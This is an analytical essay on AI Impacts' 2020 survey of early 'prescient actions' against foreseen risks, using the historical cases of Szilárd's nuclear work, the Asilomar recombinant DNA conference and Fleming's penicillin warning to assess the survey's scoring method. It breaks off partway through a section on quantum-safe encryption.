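# AI Impacts' survey of early actions against foreseen risks

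## What the survey asked and how it scored cases

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa searched history for "prescient actions", meaning specific efforts to address a severe and complex problem, made far in advance and without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or much feedback on whether they were working. He spent 10 to 20 hours on 20 leads and found no clear example, but named six cases that might prove to be examples on closer study.

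The search was meant to find out whether known successes of this kind are scarce because people try and fail or because hardly anyone tries. The difference matters for AI because much of the work on AI risk also starts early, concerns a threat nobody has met before, and gets little feedback along the way. The scarcity gives some historical support for pessimism about AI safety work if earlier efforts like that mostly failed, but not if almost nobody made them, since there would then be no track record to judge by.

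AI Impacts is a research group that tries to work out how AI will develop, partly by surveying AI researchers and collecting data on the speed of progress. Its researcher Katja Grace discussed this work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). Korzekwa has also written for AI Impacts about AI systems that play the video game StarCraft II and about how major new technologies come about.

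### Where the question came from

The project started in 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He wanted to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone could act on such risks when people knew so little about AI. Aaronson turned out to be doubtful because he thought AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser strengthened the objection by asking how anyone could know now what to do about AI, even if it had a fair chance of arriving later this century.

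In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) planned a research project by email. Jonah Sinick, whom MIRI had asked to do the research, would look for historical evidence on whether targeted action can improve how a specific distant event turns out. Such action might have no lasting effect, fail to achieve its aim or backfire. Muehlhauser reasoned that if it usually fails in one of these ways, narrow technical research on AI looks unpromising, and it would be better to do broad work that would help in any future crisis, such as improving the institutions that make decisions.

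In July, Sinick posted *Can we know what to do about AI?* on the discussion site LessWrong under the name JonahS (2013). He asked readers for cases in which people had predicted something ten or more years out and acted on the prediction. His starting list ran from Svante Arrhenius's 1896 prediction of global warming to a policy think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India around 1980. It included the two cases that later became the survey's benchmarks, Leó Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction and the 1975 Asilomar Conference on the safety of recombinant DNA. Readers added more, including the Y2K repairs and the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1843. Y2K and religious apocalypse both appear in the 2020 results.

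Sinick's part of the project produced an interim summary, MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), which covered only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions.

The criteria came two years later. Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, talked to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, drew six features from that conversation: a novel threat, little concern among well-credentialed scientists, a complicated prediction, a solution useful only against the predicted problem, little feedback, and action at least fifteen years ahead. The criteria therefore reflect a sceptic's doubts, and a past effort that met all six and still worked would be direct evidence against the view that these features doom an effort.

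Grace and her colleagues then looked for more examples. *Examples of early action on risks*, a page by AI Impacts, set out the question of whether early action fails or is never tried, and listed a handful of candidates, including three actions by Szilárd and a novel by H. G. Wells. In August 2015 the group offered anyone $20 to $100 for a one-sentence description, with a citation, of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years away (AI Impacts 2015). More novel risks and more specific solutions earned more. Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, presented the offer as an experiment in research method. The offer closed in November 2016.

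Korzekwa's 2020 survey kept Berger's features, but added severity as a seventh criterion and lowered the threshold from fifteen years to ten. A note in the survey credits the whole set to Berger, but severity is not on Grace's list. The lower threshold admits more cases, which makes it more notable that none clearly qualified.

### The seven criteria and their weights

Each case got a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a higher rating meaning a closer match to the idea of a prescient action. Two of the criteria are scored in the opposite direction from what their names suggest, so a high feedback score means there was little feedback, and a high score on scientific concern means other scientists were mostly not worried.

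| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The action came many years before the threat's expected arrival | 20 | 45.5% |
| Feedback | People had little chance to learn from mistakes while developing a solution | 10 | 22.7% |
| Complexity of prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast and did not follow plainly from the problem | 5 | 11.4% |
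| Novelty | No solution to a past threat would do, even with changes | 3 | 6.8% |
| Severity | The threat was grave and of global importance | 2 | 4.5% |
| Scientific concern | The larger scientific community did not endorse the effort | 2 | 4.5% |
| Specificity | The solution was of little use against anything else | 2 | 4.5% |

The composite score is the weighted average of the ratings: each rating is multiplied by its weight, and the total is divided by 44. Korzekwa rated the other criteria by feel, but for lead time he estimated a number of years and converted it to a rating using a curve that gives 2.75 for no lead time, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. The curve flattens as it rises, so the first decade adds 4.35 points and the second adds 2.5.

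Korzekwa did all the rating himself, spending about 30 minutes on each case. He calls the ratings highly subjective and says he tried to avoid too many false negatives. People had taken many different actions against antibiotic resistance and geomagnetic storms, so for those cases he rated the actions most specific to the problem, which probably raises their scores a little. He also rated each case out of 10 for how promising it looked for further research, and noted whether anyone knows how the effort turned out. The outcome does not affect the composite score, so a high score means that an effort resembled work on AI risk on these criteria, whether or not it succeeded.

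Sinick's experience in 2013 gives reason to doubt a half-hour review. After a quick look at *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on population and resource depletion, he told Muehlhauser that its team had probably missed an obvious point about substituting one resource for another, and that he considered the investigation complete. Muehlhauser pressed him to check. Sinick then read the book along with its critics and defenders, and nearly reversed his view. MIRI reported that he found the book discusses substitution at length and makes no significant prediction that had turned out wrong.

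For every rating, Korzekwa gave a best guess and 10th and 90th percentile estimates. He was 80% confident that, after several hours of work on the case, his rating would fall between those two percentile estimates.

### The results

The two comparison cases, which earlier in-depth studies had covered, are in italics.

| Case | Composite score | Suitability rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Leó Szilárd* | 7.24 | – |
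| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | 7 |
| Open Quantum Safe (encryption that resists quantum computers) | 6.80 | 5 |
| Nordic Gene Bank (seed storage) | 6.74 | 4 |
| Geomagnetic storm preparation | 6.74 | 5 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.74 | 5 |
| Swiss National Redoubt | 6.60 | 2 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | 6 |
| Cavendish banana and Panama disease | 6.12 | 5 |
| WIPP (US nuclear waste repository) | 6.02 | 4 |
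| *The Population Bomb* (1968 book) | 5.99 | 3 |
| Y2K | 5.76 | 4 |
| *Asilomar Conference* | 5.70 | – |
| Cold War civil defence | 5.29 | 3 |
| Religious apocalypse | 4.88 | 2 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | 4 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 4.18 | 4 |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 | 3 |
| English policy reform, 1800s | 3.89 | 2 |
| Clair Patterson (leaded petrol) | 3.74 | 2 |
| US–Soviet missile gap | 3.22 | 2 |
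| PQCrypto 2006 (cryptography conference) | not scored | 4 |

Korzekwa scored 19 of the 20 leads. He left out the PQCrypto conference because he still had too little information on it after 45 minutes. AI Impacts published an average score of 5.6, which includes the two comparison cases; without them, the average is about 5.5. No new case scored higher than Szilárd, and eleven scored higher than Asilomar, which Grace's group had already judged a weak example.

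The suitability ratings follow the composite scores only loosely. The Swiss Redoubt, a system of mountain fortifications, has a composite score of 6.60 but a suitability rating of 2, because building it was more a large investment in defence than a difficult search for a solution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a lower composite score but a suitability rating of 6. Korzekwa calls six cases promising, and six new cases have a suitability rating of 5 or more, but his discussion of promising cases covers only five of those and he puts the sixth, Fukushima, with the questionable ones. Other figures also differ slightly between the text and the table. The missile gap is 3.0 in the text and 3.22 in the table, and Asilomar is 5.6 in the text and 5.70 in the table. Behind the top two, five cases have a suitability of at least 5 according to the text, but only four do in the table. The text and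 the table may come from slightly different versions of the ratings.

Those slips matter little compared with the uncertainty in the scores, which makes the order of the table a rough sorting at best. On average, the high estimate for a case was 80% larger than the low one. For a case with a best guess of 5.5, that means a range of roughly 3.9 to 7.1, if the range is symmetric, and 7.1 is nearly the top of the table. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's best guess, and all but four had a low estimate below Asilomar's. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because Korzekwa combined the criteria as though his errors on them were independent, but a single rater who misjudges when an action took place will probably get several criteria wrong.

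### What drives the scores

Lead time and feedback together account for 30 of the 44 units of weight, or 68%. An imaginary case that rates a middling 5 on everything except lead time would have a composite score of 3.98 with no lead time, close to the Moscow–Washington hotline. It would score 5.95 with ten years, about level with *The Population Bomb*, and 7.09 with twenty, just below antibiotic resistance. Changing only the estimate of how many years ahead somebody acted can therefore move a case through most of the table. Because the lead-time scale starts at 2.75, having no lead time still adds 1.25 points to the composite score.

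Feedback has half that weight, and one point on it moves the composite by 10/44, or 0.23. That is more than the 0.13 gap between Szilárd and antibiotic resistance. If Korzekwa had rated antibiotic resistance one point higher on feedback, it would have overtaken Szilárd, reversing the finding that no new case scored higher than the old benchmark.

The weights also distort the survey's account of where past cases differ most from the ideal. Korzekwa says the cases were least prescient on feedback and lead time, because each lowered the average case's composite score by 1.35 points. He says they were most analogous on severity, novelty and specificity, because those lowered it by only 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. But the points lost on a criterion depend on its weight as well as its ratings. Dividing each loss by the criterion's share of the total weight shows how far its average rating fell below 10.

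| Criterion | Average loss | Share of weight | Implied average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 1.35 | 45.5% | 7.0 |
| Severity | 0.20 | 4.5% | 5.6 |
| Novelty | 0.30 | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| Specificity | 0.20 | 4.5% | 5.6 |
| Feedback | 1.35 | 22.7% | 4.1 |
| Complexity and scientific concern, combined | 1.03 (remainder) | 15.9% | 3.5 |

Lead time ties for worst when the scores are weighted, but it has the highest unweighted average, as Korzekwa acknowledges in note 6. That average, 7.0, corresponds to about ten years on his scale, as expected from a search for actions taken ten years ahead. The three "most analogous" criteria have mediocre unweighted scores, but they lower the weighted total little because their weights are small.

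The finding on feedback is more reliable, though the exact average is uncertain. The text gives 3.8, the weighted loss implies 4.1, and the unweighted loss of 0.77 that Korzekwa also reports implies 4.6. All three are low, so in most cases the people involved got a fair amount of feedback.

Feedback may not have been the *weakest* axis. The five losses that Korzekwa reports add up to 3.40, but the average score in the table, 5.57, implies a total loss of 4.43. The missing 1.03 points must come from complexity of prediction and scientific concern. Because those two axes have a small combined weight, a loss of that size implies an average rating of about 3.5, lower than any of the three figures for feedback. This estimate is rough because the text and table don't match in places, but it suggests that the typical past case differed from the ideal at least as much because its solution was fairly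 obvious, or because scientists already supported it, as because feedback was available.

### Which cases people remember

The list of cases is biased toward successes, as readers pointed out in 2013. Commenting on the post by JonahS, Carl Shulman noted that many of the candidate cases are famous because someone was prescient or had an impact. He said this makes the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless", though systematic differences between the two could still be interesting. John Maxwell similarly argued that correct predictions are associated with better-known issues, so any such list will include too many of them.

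Sinick replied that "meaningless" seemed too strong and asked what selection effect Shulman had in mind. He added that he was already looking at the systematic differences, not simply counting successes and failures.

That defence is reasonable for what Sinick was doing, but it works less well for the 2020 survey. Korzekwa does not compute a success rate, so he avoids the error Shulman warned about. But comparing successes with failures requires knowing which cases succeeded, and the composite does not include outcomes. He found leads through internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty, all of which favour cases that somebody remembered and wrote down. An early effort that achieved nothing may leave little trace, and so may a precaution that prevented the disaster entirely.

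A reader of *How effectively can we plan for future decades* on LessWrong suggested avoiding this problem by picking a domain in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance the first hundred studies that a database search returns. Muehlhauser returned to the problem in a 2019 essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, complaining that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed badly. A systematic sample would have taken far longer than 10 to 20 hours. Without one, finding no clear example among 20 leads is equally consistent with people rarely trying to act this early and with people trying fairly often but everyone forgetting.

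## Szilárd and Asilomar, the two cases used for comparison

Grace wrote the in-depth studies of both cases for MIRI. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, fled Germany in 1933 and soon started worrying about atomic bombs. That was about five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes such bombs possible. The survey scores his three actions as a single case, though they differ a lot in how early they came and how well they worked.

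### The secret patent

In September 1933 Szilárd read that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilárd recalled thinking about this as he crossed a London street. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass would sustain a chain reaction.

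Szilárd applied for a patent on the idea in March 1934 and kept revising the application until April 1935. The War Office refused to keep the patent secret. According to AI Impacts, the Admiralty agreed to do so in February 1936, after the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann wrote in support. Szilárd told the Admiralty that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

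This was a good prediction, made eleven years before the first bomb. The lead time in the survey's sense is harder to determine, because it depends on when Szilárd *expected* the threat to arrive. AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected it to be at least fifteen years away. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Grace interviewed in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), was unsure how concrete a threat Szilárd saw.

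Few scientists shared Szilárd's interest. The physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett showed no enthusiasm, and Blackett told him he might get money for such a fantastic idea in Russia, but not in England. Szilárd needed £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

The feedback Szilárd got was all discouraging. Beryllium, his first candidate, had looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He later investigated indium, which did not work either. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal. His experiments had correctly ruled out particular elements, but because of them he gave up on an idea that was about to prove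 right.

The purpose of the patent is unclear. Szilárd remembered wanting to keep the idea secret, while Wellerstein thinks he wanted the British authorities to notice it and pay for research. Grace left the question open. According to MIRI's summary of her study, *New report*, she concluded that the patent achieved neither aim. The patent stayed secret until 1949, but that could not stop other people from discovering fission and publishing it. British money might have made things worse. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not started his search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first.

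### Bomb, reactor or neither

Wellerstein analyzed the patent in detail on his blog Restricted Data and concluded that it describes "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". The patent's main example alternates two reactions. A carbon nucleus absorbs two neutrons bound together and emits a single neutron, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and emits another bound pair. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain never grows, and the two reactions together release about a hundredth of the energy of one fission.

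Szilárd also suggested that beryllium might emit two separate neutrons. That chain would grow, but Wellerstein calculates that the reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it. Szilárd had no evidence that any element would do what he needed. An early draft, which described chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, was closer to the truth. But he picked them because they are radioactive, which does not show that an element can sustain a chain reaction.

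Wellerstein therefore thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent in 1934. In his view, the patent was valuable because it prepared Szilárd, who had been thinking about chain reactions for five years when news of fission arrived and could quickly tell which of his ideas had been good.

A commenter called Gene objected that the particles assumed in the patent were respectable speculation at the time. Rutherford had proposed bound pairs of neutrons in 1920, in the same talk in which he proposed the neutron. Gene also argued that the beryllium reaction should have released energy according to the masses published in 1934, so the error was the fault of the people who had measured those masses. He quoted Szilárd's statement that above a critical thickness he could "produce an explosion", and argued that this is how a nuclear weapon works. Wellerstein accepted that the particles were legitimate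 speculation, but found it odd to seek a patent on a process that depended on them. He also accused Gene of picking out whatever had turned out to be right.

Gene makes a good case that Szilárd was no crank and that he had a bomb in mind. But the patent gave the British very little to act on, because its mechanisms could not have worked. The historian Spencer Weart says the chain reactions Szilárd was considering in those years could not have worked either.

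### The campaign for secrecy

Szilárd first proposed secrecy in 1935. He suggested to Lindemann that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*). He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists found scientific secrecy alien, and nothing came of the proposal.

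Szilárd tried again in January 1939, once he knew about fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

By this time Szilárd could test his fear. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in one afternoon, on 3 March, he and the physicist Walter Zinn saw that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Three other émigré physicists, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, now joined his campaign. Fermi disliked it but gave way to the majority and agreed to delay his own paper. Blackett, who had been discouraging about the chain reaction, supported the plan in Britain, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that it would work.

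Szilárd's plan to keep fission results secret failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold the number of neutrons released per fission. His team had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Weart lists several reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he worried that if rivals published first, his team would struggle to get funding. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. Fermi had written to him two days after Szilárd's first letter without mentioning secrecy. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

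Physicists eventually began withholding results, more than a year after the first attempt to persuade them. In 1940 they withheld, among other results, the discovery that a reactor could make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein calls the campaign Szilárd's most important role. It led to the first serious security review of physics papers, which later developed into the secrecy system of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

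Szilárd's five years of thinking helped less with the physics than one might expect. He spent a week or more of January 1939 in bed with a fever, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had independently thought of neutron emission and a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team was the first to publish. Szilárd did have a plan for secrecy ready, and the scheme that Weisskopf cabled to Paris was much like the one Szilárd had proposed in 1935, which everyone had turned down at the time. This was a real but modest benefit of early thinking.

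### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 Szilárd sought government funding. The Army and the Navy turned him down, so he went to Albert Einstein. In a letter of 2 August, they told President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and urged him to support uranium research in America. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, the economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, and a new government committee on uranium met ten days later. The bomb was still six years away, but fission was established, and Szilárd had laboratory results and the support of several eminent physicists.

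The letter is famous as the origin of the Manhattan Project, and Physics World describes it that way. But Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein told her that the committee only financed experiments on whether bombs and reactors were feasible, and that by 1941 the Americans had largely decided that a bomb would be too difficult. Then a British committee reported that the United States could probably build one. The chairman of the American committee did not pass the report on, but a British emissary who came to find out what had happened to it persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who took control of the work and pushed it towards production.

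Wellerstein suspects that another part of the government would have set up a similar committee anyway, though he admits that this is speculative and that his interpretations are stronger than most historians'. Still, the British report is a specific alternative explanation for what happened in 1941, so the letter is weak evidence that early warnings work.

Szilárd had even less success later in the war, when he tried to prevent the use of the bomb on Japanese cities. In a report on these efforts, reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that access and expertise are not enough to reliably influence such decisions without the power to make them.

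### Which Szilárd did the survey score?

Szilárd's action with the long lead time failed. His most successful action came about six years before the bomb, when everyone in the field knew about fission. His composite score of 7.24 combines the two.

The survey's lead-time scale is a root logistic curve. The formula 10/√(1 + e^((10 − *t*)/4)), where *t* is the number of years, passes through the scale's three published points, so it can give ratings for the years between them. The last column multiplies each rating by the weight of lead time, 20/44.

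| Act | Years ahead | Lead-time rating | Points in the composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, if Szilárd expected bombs in fifteen years | 15 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Patent, counting to the first bomb | 11 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Secrecy campaign or letter, 1939 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

If Korzekwa's score for Szilárd is based on eleven years, replacing the patent with the secrecy campaign and keeping every other rating the same would lower it from 7.24 to about 6.2. Six of the new cases would then score higher than Szilárd. If the score is based on fifteen years, the same change would lower it to about 5.6, just below Asilomar.

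Even that rates the secrecy campaign too highly. By 1939 Szilárd had experiments to learn from and well-known scientists on his side, so his ratings for feedback and scientific concern should fall as well. The patent may deserve its place at the top of the table, since the composite doesn't measure outcomes. But combining the patent's lead time with the secrecy campaign's success doesn't produce a precedent for successful early action.

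### Asilomar

The second case started with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but stopped after the scientist Robert Pollack raised concerns. A year later, new methods made this kind of work much easier.

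In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments, and everyone complied. The Asilomar Conference in February 1975 ended the moratorium and produced guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and deferred the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the years as new evidence came in.

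Grace compared this case with AI safety work on each of Berger's six features. The predictions were similarly complex, since both relied on speculative arguments from several fields that people didn't know well. Feedback was scarce in both, because nobody can easily retrieve an organism that has escaped. The solutions were mostly specific to the danger, especially the moratorium, which held up promising research. Better laboratory safety, though, was worth having anyway. Novelty matched less well, because although the organisms were new, biologists already knew about mutants, dangerous germs and species introduced from other continents.

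The other two features fit badly. Eminent scientists led the effort, and three of the five conference organisers won Nobel Prizes, whereas Grace noted in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. There was disagreement at Asilomar too. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind. Lead time fit worst, because the experiments were already possible and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that people spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

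This makes the survey's score of 5.70 for Asilomar look too high. With no lead time, the case would get 1.25 points from that criterion, so its other six ratings would have to average about 8.2 to reach that score, which is hard to believe when so many leading scientists were worried. Korzekwa probably gave it a longer lead time, because he groups it with threats that could strike at any moment but were unlikely enough in any one year that a reasonable person might expect them a decade or more away. If he used ten years, changing that to zero would lower the score to about 3.7, near the bottom of the table. The finding that eleven new cases score higher than Asilomar therefore depends on the choice of lead time, and on Grace's reading of the history, more than eleven would.

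The feared dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. But laboratory safety improved, at a time when people from other fields were handling microbes with methods that shocked experienced microbiologists. The scientists also avoided government regulation, as many of them had wanted. However, Baltimore thinks worry about engineered organisms probably drew attention away from natural bioweapons, which are likely still more effective.

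The precautions may still have been justified. As Grace points out, the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think that disaster was more likely than not, and a small chance of a very large catastrophe can justify some delay. Rabi made the same point to Fermi about Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent. Someone who sensibly guards against ten such risks, each with a one-in-ten chance of being real, should expect nine of the precautions to prove unnecessary.

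Judging the decision depends on what the scientists could have known in 1975, and experts still disagree about that. Grace found neither strong evidence that the world had come close to disaster nor a strong argument for safety that the scientists should have spotted. She tentatively sides with the majority of scientists at the time, who thought the concern was worth acting on.

It is also unclear whether the guidelines would have been enough if the danger had been real. They would have helped somewhat, although the weakened bacteria that scientists developed for safer experiments proved hardier than expected. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about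 a month.

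## The cases judged promising, checked against the record

The five cases Korzekwa describes as promising are antibiotic resistance, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Open Quantum Safe, geomagnetic storm preparation and Panama disease. The missing sixth case may be Fukushima or the 2006 PQCrypto conference, which he mentions alongside Open Quantum Safe.

Antibiotic resistance has the highest score of the five and the highest suitability rating. It also has the most serious factual problem.

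### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and about a decade later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began turning it into a usable drug. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1945. Fleming (1945) ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, by warning that people might one day buy the drug in shops, take too little of it and breed resistant microbes. He imagined a Mr X who treats his own sore throat with too small a dose and then infects his wife, who dies because penicillin no longer works.

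Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, thought the warning about antibiotic resistance was an early one about a problem few people knew of. He found the case broadly similar to AI risk on most criteria, except that people had feedback throughout. He also wrote that the warning came more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria.

That date is wrong. In his lecture, just before the passage Korzekwa quotes in a note, Fleming says that it is easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory and that "the same thing has occasionally happened in the body".

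Scientists had already been documenting resistance for five years. In 1940 Chain and Edward Abraham found that *E. coli* makes an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Within three hours of being mixed with an extract of the bacteria, the drug had completely lost its power to stop bacterial growth, according to *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026). In 1941 Florey's team reported growing staphylococci, a common cause of wound infections, in rising concentrations of penicillin until the bacteria were 30 times as resistant.

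Penicillin resistance appeared in patients soon after the drug was first used to treat them. Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon (1942), in *Resistance of Staphylococcus aureus to the Action of Penicillin*, studied staphylococci from 14 people receiving the drug and found increased resistance in four. In a man with a chronic bone infection, resistance rose 64-fold in 18 days, and they believed this was one reason he responded poorly. In a patient with an armpit abscess, it rose about 16-fold in two days. The study was small, but it rules out a first case in the 1960s.

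Resistant staphylococci became a serious problem in hospitals soon after the lecture. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found very few of them at London's Hammersmith Hospital before 1944. According to Orsini and colleagues, the resistant share rose from 12.5% to 38% between April 1946 and June 1947, and in 1948 Barber reported 59%.

### Where the twenty years may come from

Korzekwa may have used the date for a different germ, a mistake that could easily come from a timeline listing resistance germ by germ. Pneumococci, bacteria that cause many cases of pneumonia, took much longer to become resistant. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Papua New Guinea*, a review, traces the first known resistant pneumococcus to a patient in Sydney in 1967, 22 years after Fleming's lecture. *The multidrug-resistant PMEN1 pneumococcus is a paradigm for genetic success* also dates the first reports to the late 1960s,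 in Australia and the United States.

AI Impacts later published a full study of the case, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023). Harlan Stewart correctly dates the first resistant infections to 1942, but still credits Fleming with a warning at least 20 years ahead. He argues that resistance became an urgent, widespread problem only in the late 1960s, when drug companies were finding fewer new antibiotics and resistant staphylococci had become common outside hospitals. He admits that the problem did not become urgent at any clear point.

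The choice of that point greatly affects the score. If Korzekwa based his lead-time rating on twenty years, and the other ratings stay the same, his scale gives the following results.

| What counts as the threat's arrival | Approximate date | Years after the lecture | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant infections in patients | 1942 | 0 | 4.0 |
| A quarter of hospital staphylococci resistant | 1947 | 2 | 4.3 |
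| Penicillin on sale in a form taken by mouth | 1951 | 6 | 5.1 |
| A quarter of staphylococci outside hospitals resistant | 1956–61 | 11–16 | 6.2–6.9 |
| Urgent, widespread problem | Late 1960s | 20 or more | 7.1 |

The two dates for a quarter of staphylococci come from Chambers's *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (2001), which describes the underlying rates as approximate. With no lead time, the case falls from first to fifteenth among the 19 new cases, between the Iran nuclear deal and the Moscow–Washington hotline.

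The survey measures lead time to the date when people *expected* the threat to arrive, whereas Stewart's date is a fair answer to when resistance became urgent. Fleming seems to have expected the threat soon. In June 1945 he said that the public would demand penicillin they could take by mouth and would doubtless get it, and in September he forecast that within a year there would be enough penicillin to supply the world. Both remarks suggest a lead time of a few years.

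Companies also delayed the crisis considerably by continuing to discover new antibiotics, and it seems odd to credit that delay to Fleming's foresight.

### What Fleming did foresee

Fleming's real forecast was about how people would use penicillin. In 1945 doctors mostly gave it by injection in hospitals, so patients had little chance to underdose themselves. A physician writing in 1944 had concluded from this that resistance was less of a danger with penicillin than with the older sulfonamide drugs. Fleming foresaw that patients would later be able to underdose themselves. Stewart thinks each step of the prediction was probably easy for someone following the research, but hard for anyone who wasn't.

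The problem took hold first in hospitals, where doctors controlled the doses, rather than in the way Fleming had described. Barber linked the rise to a minority of resistant strains spreading between patients, and she later found that nurses quickly began carrying them in their noses. Chambers reports that most staphylococci outside hospitals were still thought to be susceptible in the early 1950s. Danish researchers examined more than 2,000 blood samples in 1957–66 and found that 65–70% of the staphylococci from outside hospitals were resistant, compared with 85–90% of those from inside.

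Fleming's advice was also incomplete. His moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." Chambers thinks exposing bacteria to antibiotics inevitably produces resistance and wants to minimize that exposure, which often means not using the drug at all. In 1948 Barber was already complaining about doctors who gave penicillin indiscriminately, especially to prevent infection.

The threat was also less novel than Stewart judged. Stewart calls it very novel for 1945, on the grounds that earlier drug resistance was poorly documented and understood, but Orsini and colleagues make a good case against this. Between 1907 and 1909, Paul Ehrlich saw the parasites that cause sleeping sickness become resistant after repeated small doses of arsenic compounds. Doctors in Baltimore saw gonorrhoea resist sulfonamides in 1937, and by 1944 those drugs were failing in more than 30% of cases. The doctors who reported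 this wanted sulfonamides sold only on prescription. So others had already seen much the same problem and proposed much the same remedy before Fleming spoke.

### Did the warning work?

Britain acted within two years. In June 1947 the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, asked Parliament to make penicillin available to individuals only through a doctor or vet. According to Hansard (1947), he had consulted Fleming and three other experts, who all agreed that unrestricted sale would be a grave danger to public health. Bevan seems to have misunderstood part of the science, since he described a patient becoming immune to the drug's benefits. Another member, Hugh Linstead, pointed out that the microbes could become resistant, as had happened among troops treated for venereal disease in Italy.

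The bill became law, and Fleming's reputation clearly helped. The case is an encouraging example of an early warning that changed policy. But the experts agreed, and members of Parliament were already citing resistant infections, so it is poor evidence about acting without scientific support or before a threat exists.

Plenty of feedback was also available. Scientists could breed resistant bacteria in a few weeks, and hospitals could count resistant strains. But people often didn't look for this evidence or paid it little attention. Stewart found no study from before 1957 of how common resistance was outside hospitals, and Barber's trials of restricted antibiotic use attracted little notice.

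Governments soon weakened their own precautions. In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. American farmers began adding them to feed, and regulators licensed the medicated feed in 1951. Britain followed in 1953, although one member of Parliament asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". In 1969 a government-commissioned report called for a partial ban. Resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. As Stewart concludes, Fleming and his colleagues probably made things better, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

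### Quantum-safe encryption

Open Quantum Safe has a composite score of 6.80 and a suitability rating of 5. Korzekwa liked the case because it concerns a novel threat that people had to forecast decades ahead, though he found little about how the project began.

The threat is to public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic. Anyone can use a public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key includes a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

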